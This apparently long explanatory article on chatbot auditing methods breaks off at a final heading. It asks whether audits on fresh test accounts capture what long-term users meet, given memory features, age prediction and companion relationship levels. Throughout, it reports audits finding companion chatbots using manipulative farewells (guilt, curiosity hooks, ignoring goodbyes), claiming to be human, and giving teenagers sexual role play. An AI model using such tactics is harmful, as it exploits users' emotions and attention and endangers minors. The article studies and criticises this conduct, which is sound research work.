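# Do chatbot audits on new test accounts show what long-term users experience?

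## How chatbot audits use test accounts, and what is in dispute

Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Replika. Researchers and journalists who want to know how these products treat people usually cannot see users' conversations, so they run audits. In an audit, the auditor systematically tests a deployed system by sending it chosen inputs and recording its outputs, in this case without access to its internals. *Auditing Algorithms* (Metaxa, Park and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar definition, quoted in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023), and adds that the purpose is to infer workings that outsiders cannot inspect.

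Many recent audits look for chatbot behavior that may work against the user, such as flattery, manipulation, or attempts to prolong a conversation the user wants to end. Auditors mostly look for it in short conversations on new accounts. Someone who has used the same chatbot for a year has an account full of saved notes and old conversations, which can change the chatbot's replies. The dispute is over whether findings from new accounts also hold for long-term users.

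### Why auditors create accounts

A test account, or sock puppet, is an account that researchers create and control while posing as an ordinary user. In *Auditing Algorithms*, Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) introduced the sock-puppet audit as one of five ways to study an internet platform from outside. They took the idea from studies of discrimination. In the 1970s the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed audits to detect racial discrimination in housing, and later researchers mailed employers matched résumés that differed only in the applicant's name. A sock-puppet audit applies the same logic, using false accounts instead of hired actors.

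Auditors use test accounts mainly because companies treat their algorithms and user logs as proprietary. Independent auditors typically have only black-box access, meaning that they can supply inputs and observe outputs (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026, *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*). Test accounts also let auditors control exactly what the "user" says, so that two conversations can differ in only one respect, and they avoid exposing any real person. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) used invented people to study what chatbots retain about health, credit cards and social security numbers. They therefore knew exactly which facts each account had received, and they chose unusual values so that a chatbot could not produce them from general knowledge.

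Sandvig and colleagues themselves had doubts about sock puppets. They preferred to recruit real people as testers, and they expected US computer-crime law to make sock puppets unworkable in many important cases. Morosini and colleagues, however, point to a 2018 court decision that they read as allowing researchers to break platforms' terms of service. Sandvig and colleagues also raised an early form of the present dispute in their 2014 paper, writing that because algorithms often personalize, individual investigations are unlikely to give a broad picture of how a system works across its users.

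### One question, four settings

Suppose an auditor suspects that a chatbot discourages people from leaving, and tests this by asking, "It's late, should I log off now?" The auditor can ask the same question in four settings.

The cheapest method is to test the model without the consumer app. Developers sell access to their models through a programming interface (API), which lets an auditor's software send questions and receive answers directly. Wang, Ho and Koyejo call this an offline evaluation in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025). Each question goes separately to a model with no memory of earlier exchanges. The model receives the seven-word question and any instructions the tester adds, but not the app's hidden instructions, and the app's filters do not screen its reply. An auditor can try to rebuild these layers, but Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke warn in *A Framework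 for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) that a copy is unlikely to be faithful if the auditor does not know the real system's instructions.

The auditor can instead type the question into the app from a fresh account, a test account with no earlier conversations or saved memories. This tests the real product, but the product has almost no information about the user. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) used a similar setup in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*. They registered new email addresses, bought ChatGPT subscriptions, and held every conversation in the app's temporary mode so that no conversation could influence the next.

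An aged account is a test account on which researchers build up conversations, memories or time since sign-up before measuring anything. Our auditor might chat for three weeks as a divorced night-shift nurse and only then ask about logging off. *Dead Men Tell No Tales* (2025), a study of what chatbots do with the data of the dead, is a small early example. It gave six ChatGPT and Replika accounts a false name, age, hobbies and credit card number, then waited a day before asking its questions. Jarin and colleagues did the same on a far larger scale, with automated conversations in five products.

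Finally, auditors can run a field evaluation, in which real users ask the questions from their own accounts. Wang, Ho and Koyejo recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users, who pasted 13 set prompts into their chatbots and copied the answers into a survey. One prompt asked for five company recommendations. Tesla appeared in 93% of the answers obtained through the programming interface and in 35% of those from real users' accounts.

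Settings closer to real use do not always reveal more of what an auditor is looking for, so a result in one setting cannot be treated as a minimum for another. Comparisons between the bare model and the app show this. Kirgis and colleagues ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, in which a second model played a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behavior through the programming interface as in the app. With GPT-5 the difference was smaller, and the app showed more harmful behavior. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, also found differences in both directions across seven systems and nine tests. On a test of sycophancy, the excessive agreement with or flattery of a user, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28 percentage points worse in the app, but for some other pairings of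 system and test the app scored better. Neither comparison involved any user history, so they do not show how history affects results.

### What a fresh account measures

The question can be put exactly. Let Y be the behavior of interest, here a reply that discourages the user from leaving. Let h be the account's history, meaning everything the product has accumulated about the user and may draw on when it answers. Write p(h) for the probability that the reply shows Y when the account's history is h. An audit on fresh accounts estimates

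p(∅),

the rate when the history is empty. Long-term users meet a different quantity,

R = Σ w(h) · p(h),

where the sum runs over the histories that such users actually have, and w(h) is the share of their log-off messages that come from accounts with history h. Someone who says goodnight to a chatbot every evening therefore counts for more in R than someone who does so twice a year.

The definitions do not set any relationship between R and p(∅). For example, suppose that new accounts on a hypothetical app show Y in 30% of tests. Among long-term users, three quarters of log-off messages come from people who use the app for practical tasks, and one quarter from people who use it for company. The table shows three possible sets of rates.

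| Type of long-term account | Share of log-off messages | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practical tasks | 75% | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| Company | 25% | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| All long-term accounts (R) | 100% | 40% | 20% | 30% |

In case A, the fresh-account figure is too low because the app has learned which users are lonely and appeals to them more. In case B, the figure is too high because most people have told the chatbot to be brief and the product has saved that instruction, although people who came for company still encounter the behavior far more often than new users do. In case C, the figure exactly matches the average for long-term users but is wrong for every one of them.

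Averages concealed differences of this sort in a study of the social network X. Morosini and colleagues ran 1,120 automated accounts and varied the age, gender or location that the platform could see while holding each account's behavior policy fixed. Averaged over all accounts, these changes mostly had no effect on what the platform showed, but there were effects for particular types of user, some positive and some negative.

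The weights w(h) are hard to guess for two reasons. First, a user's history depends partly on the product itself. Morosini and colleagues describe it as a running record of what the platform served and how the user responded, each shaping the next, so there are far too many possible histories to test one by one. Second, long-term users are the people who stayed. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports an experiment in which manipulative replies to a goodbye made people more inclined to stop using the app. If people act on that inclination, some of those who saw the behavior most will have left before anyone counts the long-term users, and the remaining histories will come disproportionately from users who saw less of it or minded it less.

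So the rate measured on new accounts is not a lower bound on the rate for long-term users. An auditor who reports that the app does this to "at least" 30% of long-term users is assuming that account history does not, on balance, reduce the behavior. That may well be true of a given product, but it needs evidence from accounts that have a history.

### Existence, frequency and absence

How much this matters depends on what the auditor claims. The audit by De Freitas and colleagues is a good example because its results can support stronger or weaker claims. They tested six companion apps, which offer friendship, romance or emotional support. In each of 200 conversations per app, a language model playing the user exchanged four messages with the chatbot and then said goodbye, and the researchers classified the reply. Five of the apps tried to keep the user from leaving in an average of 37.4%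 of conversations, by appealing to guilt, hinting that the user would miss something, or acting as if the user could not leave.

Tests on new accounts do show that the behavior exists. Cen and Alur point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) that evidence from black-box tests can be attributed definitively to the system under test, and an empty account history does not weaken this. De Freitas and colleagues also infer that the tactics are part of the apps' default behavior, since they appeared after only four exchanges. This seems right, because the apps do not need a long history with a user to produce such replies, but it leaves open whether a long history makes them more or less common. The claim that a behavior exists is also a modest one. In *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (2026), Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria catalogue 37 manipulative designs and illustrate some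 of them with chatbot replies, which they state show how a pattern can appear and are not reproducible output.

A claim about frequency depends much more on the account's history. The 37.4% is an estimate for a new user who leaves after four exchanges, and there is some reason to think that real goodbyes happen under different conditions. De Freitas and colleagues found that in conversations between real people and chatbots, farewells grew more likely as conversations grew longer, and appeared in more than half of the most engaged ones. That finding concerns the length of a single conversation, not the age of the account, but it raises the same difficulty. Comparisons between products are no more reliable. The apps ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz, and the order could change if one of them personalizes more than another. Wang, Baumann and colleagues found that rankings shifted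 even between the bare model and the app. Across their tests, the two rankings of the same seven systems had an average correlation of only 0.52.

Tests on new accounts provide the weakest evidence when they are used to show that a behavior is absent. The sixth app, Flourish, which its makers present as a wellness product, produced no manipulative farewell in 200 attempts. Barring chance, this shows that the behavior is rare or absent for new users. Extending that finding to long-term users would require showing that the behavior's probability, p(h), stays near zero for every reasonably common history h. Sandvig and colleagues noted in 2014 that some algorithms may misbehave only in combination with particular data. Wang, Ho and Koyejo gave GPT-4o mini 514 exam questions, sometimes preceded by part of a real user's earlier conversation. For 23% of the questions, at least one answer given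 after such a conversation had not appeared in ten attempts without one. Exam answers are not manipulation, but the result suggests that tests without a user's history could easily miss responses that occur with one.

### Clean comparison against real use

The dispute reflects a trade-off between internal and external validity. Internal validity means that a difference in the results comes from what the researcher varied. External validity means that the result carries over to other people, places and times and, most importantly for these audits, to real use.

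New accounts improve an audit's internal validity by preventing carry-over, in which a chatbot's memory of one test conversation influences a later one. For example, an auditor who runs 200 goodbyes through one account may measure how the chatbot responds to a user who constantly says goodbye. De Freitas and colleagues therefore made a new Replika profile for every conversation. Wang, Baumann and colleagues turned off memory and chat history, opened a new chat for each question, and submitted the same question to the app and to the bare model within seconds of each other. These precautions are sensible, but they also remove what distinguishes long-term users, whose earlier conversations normally influence later ones.

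Unlike test accounts, real users' accounts have genuine histories, but researchers cannot vary these histories and often cannot see them, so it is hard to say what in an account produced a given reply. Tests on real accounts also have to be short. Wang, Ho and Koyejo stopped at 13 prompts because participants in their pilot dropped out of longer surveys. They acknowledge that their method still falls short of authentic use. Participants paste in questions written by someone else, such as one about logging off, and may not have that need themselves.

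Aged accounts are an attempt to combine a usage history with experimental control, since the researcher writes the history and can give two accounts histories that differ in a single fact. But these accounts may be less realistic than those of real users. Morosini and colleagues object that scripted sock puppets tend to be "flat" and predictable. After three weeks of use, a product's record of an invented nurse may be quite unlike its record of a real one.

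## What a long-used account contains that a new one lacks

In the formula above, h stood for everything a product has accumulated about a user. Some of this, such as notes about the user and passages from old conversations, reaches the model as text alongside the user's new message. Other parts affect the chatbot's replies without ever appearing as text. For instance, a product may use an account's age to decide which safety rules apply, and a companion app may keep a score that controls what its character will do. A researcher can imitate the text by pasting invented notes into a prompt, but cannot imitate an account's age or score that way.

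### How a remark becomes part of a later reply

A chatbot's underlying model does not change as one person chats with it. If the chatbot greets a returning user by name, the product has added the name to the text the model receives before answering. To do this, the product extracts a note from a conversation, stores it, selects it for a later message, and adds it to that text. Convai's *How long-term memory works*, undated documentation from a company that sells software for conversational characters, describes much the same sequence.

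Companies have changed the extraction step repeatedly. ChatGPT's first memory feature, launched in April 2024, wrote notes only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as a request to remember a trip. In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process that builds its own profile of the user from old conversations. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a more capable version began to reach paying US users in mid-2026. This version also updates notes as time passes, so that a trip to Singapore first recorded as planned is later recorded as past.

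Anthropic's older memory system for Claude summarized conversations afterwards and updated the summary within 24 hours. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes the system current in August 2026, which adds notes while the user is still chatting. For auditors who want to avoid carry-over, this means a second test conversation on the same account can now start with notes from one that ended a minute earlier.

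Deleting a ChatGPT chat does not necessarily delete a saved memory made from it, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, a help page updated around late October 2026. The same was true of Claude in August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*. An auditor therefore can't rely on clearing the chat list to make a used test account equivalent to a new one.

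Auditors can most easily overlook the step in which a chatbot selects what to use from a user's history. As of October 2026, ChatGPT looks for relevant material in that history only when doing so is likely to improve the answer. As of August 2026, Claude can search paying users' old chats, using software that finds passages related to a query and gives them to the model. A note can therefore be in an account for months without affecting a particular answer, depending largely on what the auditor asks. A question about going to bed may retrieve a user's mentions of night shifts and insomnia, while a physics question may retrieve nothing.

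ChatGPT's two kinds of memory also behave differently over time. A saved memory is a separate note that the user can inspect and delete. Chat-history recall draws more loosely on past conversations, and OpenAI says that what it recalls can change as ChatGPT updates what is most useful to remember. Two tests on the same account a month apart may therefore draw on different information even if the user has told the chatbot nothing new.

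### The same question on day 1 and day 90

Suppose Dana, a night-shift nurse, opens an account soon after a divorce and uses it most nights after work. On day 1 and again on day 90, she asks the earlier example's question, "It's late, should I log off now?" The table shows what might shape each reply. Dana and her notes are invented, but each row corresponds to something at least one company describes.

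| What shapes the reply | Day 1 | Day 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rules for the account | Possibly teen protections, while the product is unsure of her age | Adult rules |
| Saved memories | None | Works nights as a nurse; recently divorced; often feels lonely; prefers short answers |
| Recall from earlier chats | None | Twice stayed up talking until 4 a.m. and regretted it the next day |
| Current conversation | None | Thirty messages about a bad shift |
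| New message | It's late, should I log off now? | It's late, should I log off now? |

An auditor's fresh account reproduces the day-1 column quite well. On day 90, the note about loneliness might lead the model to invite the user to stay and talk, or the passage about 4 a.m. might lead it to say a firm good night. The product may also select neither, and then the day-1 and day-90 replies could differ only because of the current conversation and the account's rules.

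In *Dreaming*, OpenAI compares ChatGPT's answers to the same questions with and without memory. When a user asked what to buy for automatic flash in underwater photography, ChatGPT without memory gave a general shopping list. With memory, it recommended a particular flash trigger for the user's own camera and housing. In another example, an outdated note led ChatGPT to suggest takeout in Singapore to someone who had already gone home. OpenAI chose these examples to promote a feature, and none concerns flattery or manipulation, but they show that an account's history can change the substance of an answer as well as its tone. OpenAI also scores its memory system on how well the model uses remembered facts, so it is working to make such differences more common.

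### What ChatGPT recorded about regular users

Real accounts contain much that resembles Dana's notes. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed data from 80 ChatGPT users recruited through Prolific, a website that finds participants for studies. To qualify, people had to report using ChatGPT regularly and have at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. The participants requested their data under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and donated it to the researchers. Almost all lived in Europe or the United States, and 58 were men.

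The donated files included records of the tool that ChatGPT used to save memories, so the researchers could find 2,050 memory entries and trace each one to the message that triggered it. They concluded that ChatGPT had created 96% of the entries on its own initiative, while the other 84 followed an explicit request from the user.

That 96% is probably a little too high. The researchers detected requests by searching for words such as "remember", "save" and "note that", so they would have missed requests worded differently. The search terms they list are all English, although 30 of the 65 participants with entries wrote mainly in other languages. But these errors would have to be very large to change the finding that most memories came from ordinary conversation. An auditor who builds a history by dictating facts for the chatbot to remember is therefore imitating an unusual user.

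About 28% of the entries contained personal data as the GDPR defines it, and 52% contained psychological information, a broad category. Almost three quarters of the psychological entries recorded desires, which include everyday preferences and goals, and only 14% (about 7% of all entries) recorded emotions. But some entries contained the kind of information that someone worried about manipulation would look for, and that a new account doesn't give the model. One recorded that a user felt lonely at times, despite having friends and family, and wanted more companionship. Another recorded that a user relied heavily on ChatGPT's advice because of money problems and limited access to doctors.

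GPT-4o assigned these labels, and two of the researchers checked samples by hand. The model agreed with them 93% of the time on psychological content but only 74% on personal data, so the 28% figure is less reliable. The study also suggests that company policies don't fully predict what an account holds. OpenAI's documentation stated in January 2026 that ChatGPT would not proactively remember sensitive information unless asked, yet 35% of participants had health information in their ChatGPT memories.

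Not every note reflected what the user had said. In a separate check, GPT-4o judged that 77% of notes restated or paraphrased something in the user's history, 14% were reasonable inferences, and 9% had weak support or none. Some of the poorly supported notes came from uploaded files that GPT-4o did not see, but others were guesses. After one participant asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT recorded that the user liked Nirvana. Dash and colleagues also report that 84% of notes are directly grounded in what users wrote, but they used a looser measure, the overlap between a note's words and the user's whole history.

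Fifteen of the 80 participants had no memory entries, although they had at least 100 conversations. Long use does not guarantee a personalized account, and an auditor cannot tell from an account's age what the model will receive from it. The study counted entries from ChatGPT's older saved-memory tool. The improved memory described in OpenAI's October 2026 help page keeps a continually updated summary instead of a list of separate items, so the study's counts do not apply to users who have it.

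### What the main products remember

Other products store different things. The table below is based mainly on company help pages from 2026. The ChatGPT and Claude entries come from the pages already named. The Gemini entries come from two Google pages, *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*, from August, and a March page about Personal Intelligence, a feature that connects Gemini to a user's other Google apps. 9to5Google (2025) reported that the use of past chats was on by default when Google introduced it in August 2025. The Copilot entries come from a Microsoft privacy page online in August 2026, and the Replika entries from Replika's July 2026 explanation of its memory. The Character.AI entries are the least certain because they rest on a May 2026 news item from Blockchain News.

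| Product and date | What it can draw on | Default | User controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, October 2026 | Past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files, connected apps such as Gmail | Features vary by plan and region; no general default given | Correct or delete items; turn memory off |
| Gemini, August 2025 to August 2026 | Saved information and past chats; for some paying US users, also Gmail, Photos, Search and YouTube | Past chats on at launch; users choose which apps to connect | Edit or delete saved information; turn it off; use temporary chats |
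| Claude, August 2026 | Notes arranged by topic; for paying users, searches of old chats | On for individual plans; sensitive topics off | Read, edit or delete each topic; pause or reset memory |
| Copilot, August 2026 | Details such as name, interests and goals; data from other Microsoft products | Personalization on where available | Ask what it knows; delete items; turn it off |
| Replika, July 2026 | Visible memories and a deeper layer based on conversation history | Automatic | Add or delete visible memories; no off switch mentioned |
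| Character.AI, May 2026 | Messages the user pins; facts about characters | Collects facts automatically | Pin messages; add or edit facts |

Where memory is on by default, people who never open the settings still build up a history, though its contents depend on the product. In August 2026, Claude did not store notes on health, religion or politics unless the user opted in, and Copilot, outside its optional health feature, was designed not to personalize based on health or political views. On these products, building up a history before an audit may therefore make less difference to tests for flattery about politics than to tests about the user's work. However, Anthropic describes its exclusion as applying to stored notes and does not mention one for searches of old chats.

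A chatbot may already have data about a person the first time they use it. Microsoft explained in August 2026 that Copilot can use data from Bing, MSN, Edge and its other products, and Windows Latest (2026) had found in February that this setting was on by default. If someone first tries Copilot with a ten-year-old Microsoft account, it may be able to use years of their searches. An auditor's newly registered account has no such history, so it may misrepresent what even new users experience.

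Auditors who rely on settings that turn off memory need to check what those settings disable. As of October 2026, a temporary chat in ChatGPT can still use existing memories unless the user chooses the unpersonalized option before starting. With memory off, ChatGPT can still make limited use of context for safety in rare, high-risk situations. The summary that users can inspect does not list everything ChatGPT may draw on.

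### A conversation already under way

The thirty messages about a bad shift are the easiest item in Dana's day-90 column for an auditor to reproduce, because anyone willing to hold a long conversation can do so on a new account. The model normally receives the earlier messages in a conversation whatever the memory settings are. For example, according to Google's March 2026 page on Gemini, turning off personalization partway through a chat does not stop Gemini from using earlier parts of that chat.

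Real conversations can run much longer than those in many audits. In the study by Dash and colleagues, the conversations that produced memories contained about 22 user messages on average, while De Freitas and colleagues held four exchanges before saying goodbye. The average of 22 overstates the typical length because longer conversations give ChatGPT more chances to save something.

Some failures appear only in long conversations. The children's media organization Common Sense Media tested xAI's chatbot Grok between November 2025 and January 2026, using test accounts for ages 13 to 17. Users who reported being under 18 could reach only one companion character, a red panda called Good Rudi. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) found that in extended conversations this character began to answer in the voices of the adult companions and gave teenagers access to sexual role play.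 This product review does not establish how often the failure happens, but the testers did find it on test accounts by continuing their conversations.

### The age of the account

An account's age can affect a chatbot's behavior even when memory is not involved. On January 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rolling out age prediction in ChatGPT, which uses a separate model to estimate whether an account probably belongs to someone under 18. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the model's signals include how long the account has existed, the times of day when the person is active, usage patterns over time, and the age the user gave. If the estimate is under 18, ChatGPT applies protections that reduce content such as graphic violence and sexual, romantic or violent role play. When OpenAI is unsure of someone's age or has incomplete information, it defaults to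 the safer experience.

A new test account may well get that default because it has existed for only minutes and has no usage pattern. Entering an adult's date of birth may not prevent this. According to OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, updated around mid-November 2026, the system can place an account under teen protections even if the user gave a date of birth at sign-up. An adult's account may also move into the teen experience after months of normal use, and verification moves it out again.

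Suppose that ChatGPT tries to prolong 40% of romantic role plays under its adult rules and refuses all of them under its teen rules. If half of an auditor's new accounts fall under teen rules, the auditor will measure a rate of 20%, which is half of what adults with established accounts experience. Switching memory off on every account would not correct this error. There is no obvious reason to expect the same gap for behavior that the teen rules do not cover, such as ordinary flattery.

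The size of the problem is unknown, since OpenAI gives no figures in either document for how much account age counts or how many new adult accounts it places under teen protections. Auditors can at least look up each account's age category in its settings and report it. Where the option is available, they can also verify an account with a selfie or an identity document, after which OpenAI no longer runs age prediction on it. Verification would be practical for ten accounts but hardly for a thousand. The problem also varies by product, since Common Sense Media found in January 2026 that Grok did not use signals of this kind to identify teenagers.

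### Relationship levels in companion apps

Some companion apps keep a score that rises with use. Replika awards experience points for chatting, and these points raise the user's level. Replika's *What is XP and how does it work?* (April 2026 version) states that between levels 10 and 30 the companion may try many topics to learn what interests the user, and that by around level 50 it is usually well established and personalized. The levels may simply track how much the app has learned about the user. The help page does not describe any reply that a level unlocks.

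xAI appears to have tied behavior to the score more directly. In July 2025 it added animated companions to Grok, including Ani, a flirtatious anime character. Social Media Today reported at the launch that users had to reach a certain relationship level before a companion would move to its sexually explicit mode. MediaPost's *xAI's Chatbot 'Companions' Raise Safety, Moderation Concerns* (2025) quoted instructions from xAI under which Ani was to become much more explicit after a certain level of engagement. But Euronews (2025), which also described an "affection system" that responds to the user's choices, quoted Grok as stating that explicit user commands unlock the mode. A chatbot is a poor authority on its own design, so the press reports leave some doubt about what the score controlled.

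Common Sense Media's review is better evidence because it involved months of testing. It found that talking to a companion and doing things it "likes" raised the relationship level, and that keeping up a streak unlocked clothing for the character. This confirms that xAI rewarded continued use, but it is less certain that explicit conversation still depended on a level in 2026.

If a product does reserve some behavior for higher levels, short tests on new accounts cannot reach it. An auditor who opened a thousand accounts and exchanged four messages on each would get a more precise estimate for new users but would not see what happens at level 20. Not all troubling behavior is reserved for higher levels, though. Euronews reported that an employee of the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a US campaign group, obtained seriously inappropriate sexual content from Ani with "minimal testing",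 before turning on the explicit mode.

An auditor who wants to test Replika's higher levels has to earn them. Replika sets no daily limit on experience points, so an automated script could probably raise an account's level much faster than most people do. The account would then have a long-term user's level, but its history would cover only a few days of nonstop chatting.

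## Audits run on new accounts

Auditors who use new accounts miss everything in Dana's day-90 column but get a cleaner experiment. De Freitas and colleagues used new accounts to test how six companion apps respond to a goodbye. On average, 37.4% of the replies were manipulative. How far that average applies to people who have used an app for months depends on the study's method.

### The farewell audit of six companion apps

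The researchers first checked that people say goodbye to chatbots. About 23% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, a chatbot launched in 2008, contained a farewell. For both Flourish and a GPT-4-based companion from an earlier experiment, about 12% of conversations did. An app that manipulates people only when they say goodbye therefore cannot do so in most conversations.

In the audit, GPT-4o played the user, with instructions to keep its messages casual and ask follow-up questions. After the four exchanges, the researchers sent a goodbye chosen at random from a prepared list, such as "I think I'll log off now". Two coders judged each reply separately, and their agreement was very high for every app.

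The most common tactic, used in 34% of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that the chatbot would be hurt (21%), pressed the user to answer a question (20%) or hinted at something the user would miss (16%). In 13%, the chatbot described holding the user back or acted as if the user needed its permission to leave. In 3%, it ignored the user's goodbye and carried on. The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.

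| App | Manipulative replies out of 200 | Rate | How the researchers began each conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 118 | 59% | A random popular character |
| Talkie | 114 | 57% | A random popular character |
| Replika | 62 | 31% | A new profile |
| Character.AI | 53 | 26.5% | A random popular character |
| Chai | 27 | 13.5% | A new conversation through a programming interface |
| Flourish | 0 | 0% | A new conversation through a programming interface |

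The average of 37.4% leaves out Flourish, which the researchers included as a contrast because they expected a wellness app not to manipulate its users. The paper's abstract applies the figure to all 1,200 farewells, but the rate across all six apps was 31%. The abstract also calls the farewells "real", although GPT-4o and a prepared list supplied the user's messages in every conversation.

The researchers started fresh each time to prevent carry-over, but some of their methods removed more history than others. A new Replika profile removes all of it. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, each randomly chosen character had no history with the user, but the account itself may have had some.

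Choosing characters at random also makes the results harder to apply to long-term users. Someone attached to one character keeps returning to it, while PolyBuzz's 59% is an average over many characters. If six characters in ten always pleaded with departing users and the other four never did, the audit would find a rate of about 60%, but a user loyal to one character would see pleas either every time or never.

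Chai and Flourish had the lowest rates, and they were the only two apps that the researchers reached through a programming interface. This may be a coincidence, since the makers of a wellness app like Flourish have less reason to make it plead with users. But Kirgis and colleagues found large differences between ChatGPT's programming interface and its app, so it is less certain that Chai's rate is lower than Character.AI's.

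### Whether the behavior is a default

The apps clearly can produce these replies without a long relationship. De Freitas and colleagues also conclude that longer-term engagement does not trigger the tactics, but the audit supports this much less well. Every goodbye came after the same number of messages, so the data can't show whether the tactics become more or less common as a relationship continues.

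The mix of tactics gives some reason to expect results to change with longer use. In a later experiment, the researchers illustrated the most common tactic with the reply "You're leaving already? We were just starting to get to know each other!" That reply makes sense after four messages but would be odd after a year. If all such replies disappeared and nothing replaced them, the average for the five apps would fall from 37.4% to about 25%. But a chatbot that has exchanged declarations of love with someone for months has more material for a reply about being abandoned.

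People in long relationships with chatbots do report such behavior. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) used interviews and diaries from 16 people whose relationships had lasted from one month to two years. They described constant coaxing and emotional farewells, but this kind of data cannot provide a rate to compare with 37.4%.

### Five minutes and fifteen minutes

De Freitas and colleagues also tested how people respond to these tactics. In one experiment, 1,161 US adults chatted for 15 minutes with a companion chatbot that the researchers had built on GPT-4. They then had to say goodbye, and the chatbot gave one of six scripted replies. Those who got a neutral reply sent an average of 0.23 further messages and stayed for 16 seconds. Those who got a hint that they would miss something sent an average of 3.6 messages and stayed for 98 seconds. Participants' questionnaire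 answers suggested that they stayed out of curiosity, and the researchers found no sign that enjoyment kept them there.

The paper's Study 3 tested whether this effect depends on how long the conversation lasted. The researchers randomly assigned 1,160 people to chat for either 5 or 15 minutes. Half of each group then received a neutral goodbye, and the other half received the message "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." The hint prolonged the chat about as much after 5 minutes as after 15, with no significant difference in the extra time people spent, the messages they sent or the words they wrote.

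The result weakens the argument that manipulating new users is harmless because they aren't attached yet. But the researchers took the hint from replies in their audit and sent it to everyone in that condition, so the experiment could not measure whether PolyBuzz or Replika would send such a message more often to an established user. The harm to long-term users depends on both how often an app uses the tactic and how strongly people respond to it, and Study 3 addresses only how people respond.

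The study by De Freitas and colleagues covers very little of the range relevant to long-term use, because paid participants spent only fifteen minutes with an unfamiliar chatbot. The researchers acknowledge that much longer or more intimate conversations could strengthen other tactics, especially those that rely on guilt, and they call for long-term studies in natural settings. The curiosity effect might also weaken with repetition, since someone who has heard "one more thing" every night for a year may have learned that it is rarely worth staying for.

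### Campaign groups' audits with child personas

Campaign groups have often tested chatbots with accounts that pose as children. Torney told the US Senate that Common Sense Media had tested leading platforms with accounts modeled on teenagers (*Testimony of Robbie Torney*, 2025). Two other groups published enough detail to compare their methods with those of the farewell audit.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that campaigns against online hate and disinformation, tested ChatGPT and published the results in *Fake Friend* (2025). ParentsTogether Action's *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025) describes tests of Character.AI, where users talk to characters that other users have created. The parents' campaign group ran those tests with Heat Initiative, another child-safety organization.

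| | Center for Countering Digital Hate | ParentsTogether Action |
|---|---|---|
| Product | ChatGPT with GPT-4o, free plan | Character.AI |
| New accounts | 3 | 5 |
| Personas | Vulnerable 13-year-olds | Children aged 12 to 15 |
| Session length | Up to two hours | 15 minutes, then 30 to 60 minutes with selected characters |
| Memory | Default settings; only use of chats for training turned off | No setting given; a new private browser window for each conversation |
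| Main figure | 53% of 1,200 replies harmful | 669 harmful replies in about 50 hours |

The 53% in *Fake Friend* came from tests through OpenAI's programming interface, which involved no account and no history. The Center's researchers wrote 60 prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, and sent each one 20 times. They used the three accounts for case studies, in which ChatGPT gave harmful answers to 45 of the 60 prompts (75%). Through the programming interface, only 36 prompts (60%) got a harmful answer in any of their 20 attempts.

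The Center suggests that hidden instructions in the app may have made ChatGPT more compliant. The conversations could also explain the gap. In the app, the testers worked through 20 prompts in sessions of up to two hours, accepted some of ChatGPT's offers to continue, and reworded requests it had refused, for example by claiming the information was for a presentation. By the end of such a session, an account that started out new already had a long conversation in it.

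Most of these figures measure whether a chatbot complies with dangerous requests, not whether it manipulates users or tries to prolong a chat. The Center did record one measure of engagement-seeking. Of the 638 harmful replies from the programming interface, 297 (47%) suggested continuing the conversation, for example by offering a personalized plan.

That measure can change sharply from one model to the next. A presentation on the website of Better Internet for Kids (2026), a European online-safety initiative, summarizes a later test by the Center in which GPT-5 added follow-up prompts to 99% of its replies and the older model added them to 9%. A long-term user may experience several such updates, so if a new account is tested one year and an old account the next, part of the difference may come from model updates rather than account history.

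ParentsTogether Action's results are more direct evidence about manipulation. Its researchers classified 173 of the 669 harmful replies as emotional manipulation and addiction, or about one every 17 minutes. In these replies, characters said they were human, demanded more of the child's time or said they felt abandoned while the child was away. When the testers took breaks, many characters sent messages prompting them to return. All the adult testers reported some compulsion to keep talking longer than they had intended.

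The group's choice of characters probably raised this count. The researchers began with 50 characters that matched the personas' interests and had at least 5,000 previous interactions. After 15 minutes with each, they continued with only the 26 that offered ideas, asked questions and showed curiosity. Characters that ask questions probably keep users talking better, so the count may be too high for a randomly chosen popular character. But children presumably also abandon dull characters, so in that respect the selection may resemble the choices of users who stay.

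The private browser windows only partly prevent carry-over. A private window starts without the browser's stored data, but it does not erase anything the company has saved under the account. Each persona spoke to ten characters in the first round alone, so the accounts already had a small history when the longer conversations began.

### Contrived tests and missing history

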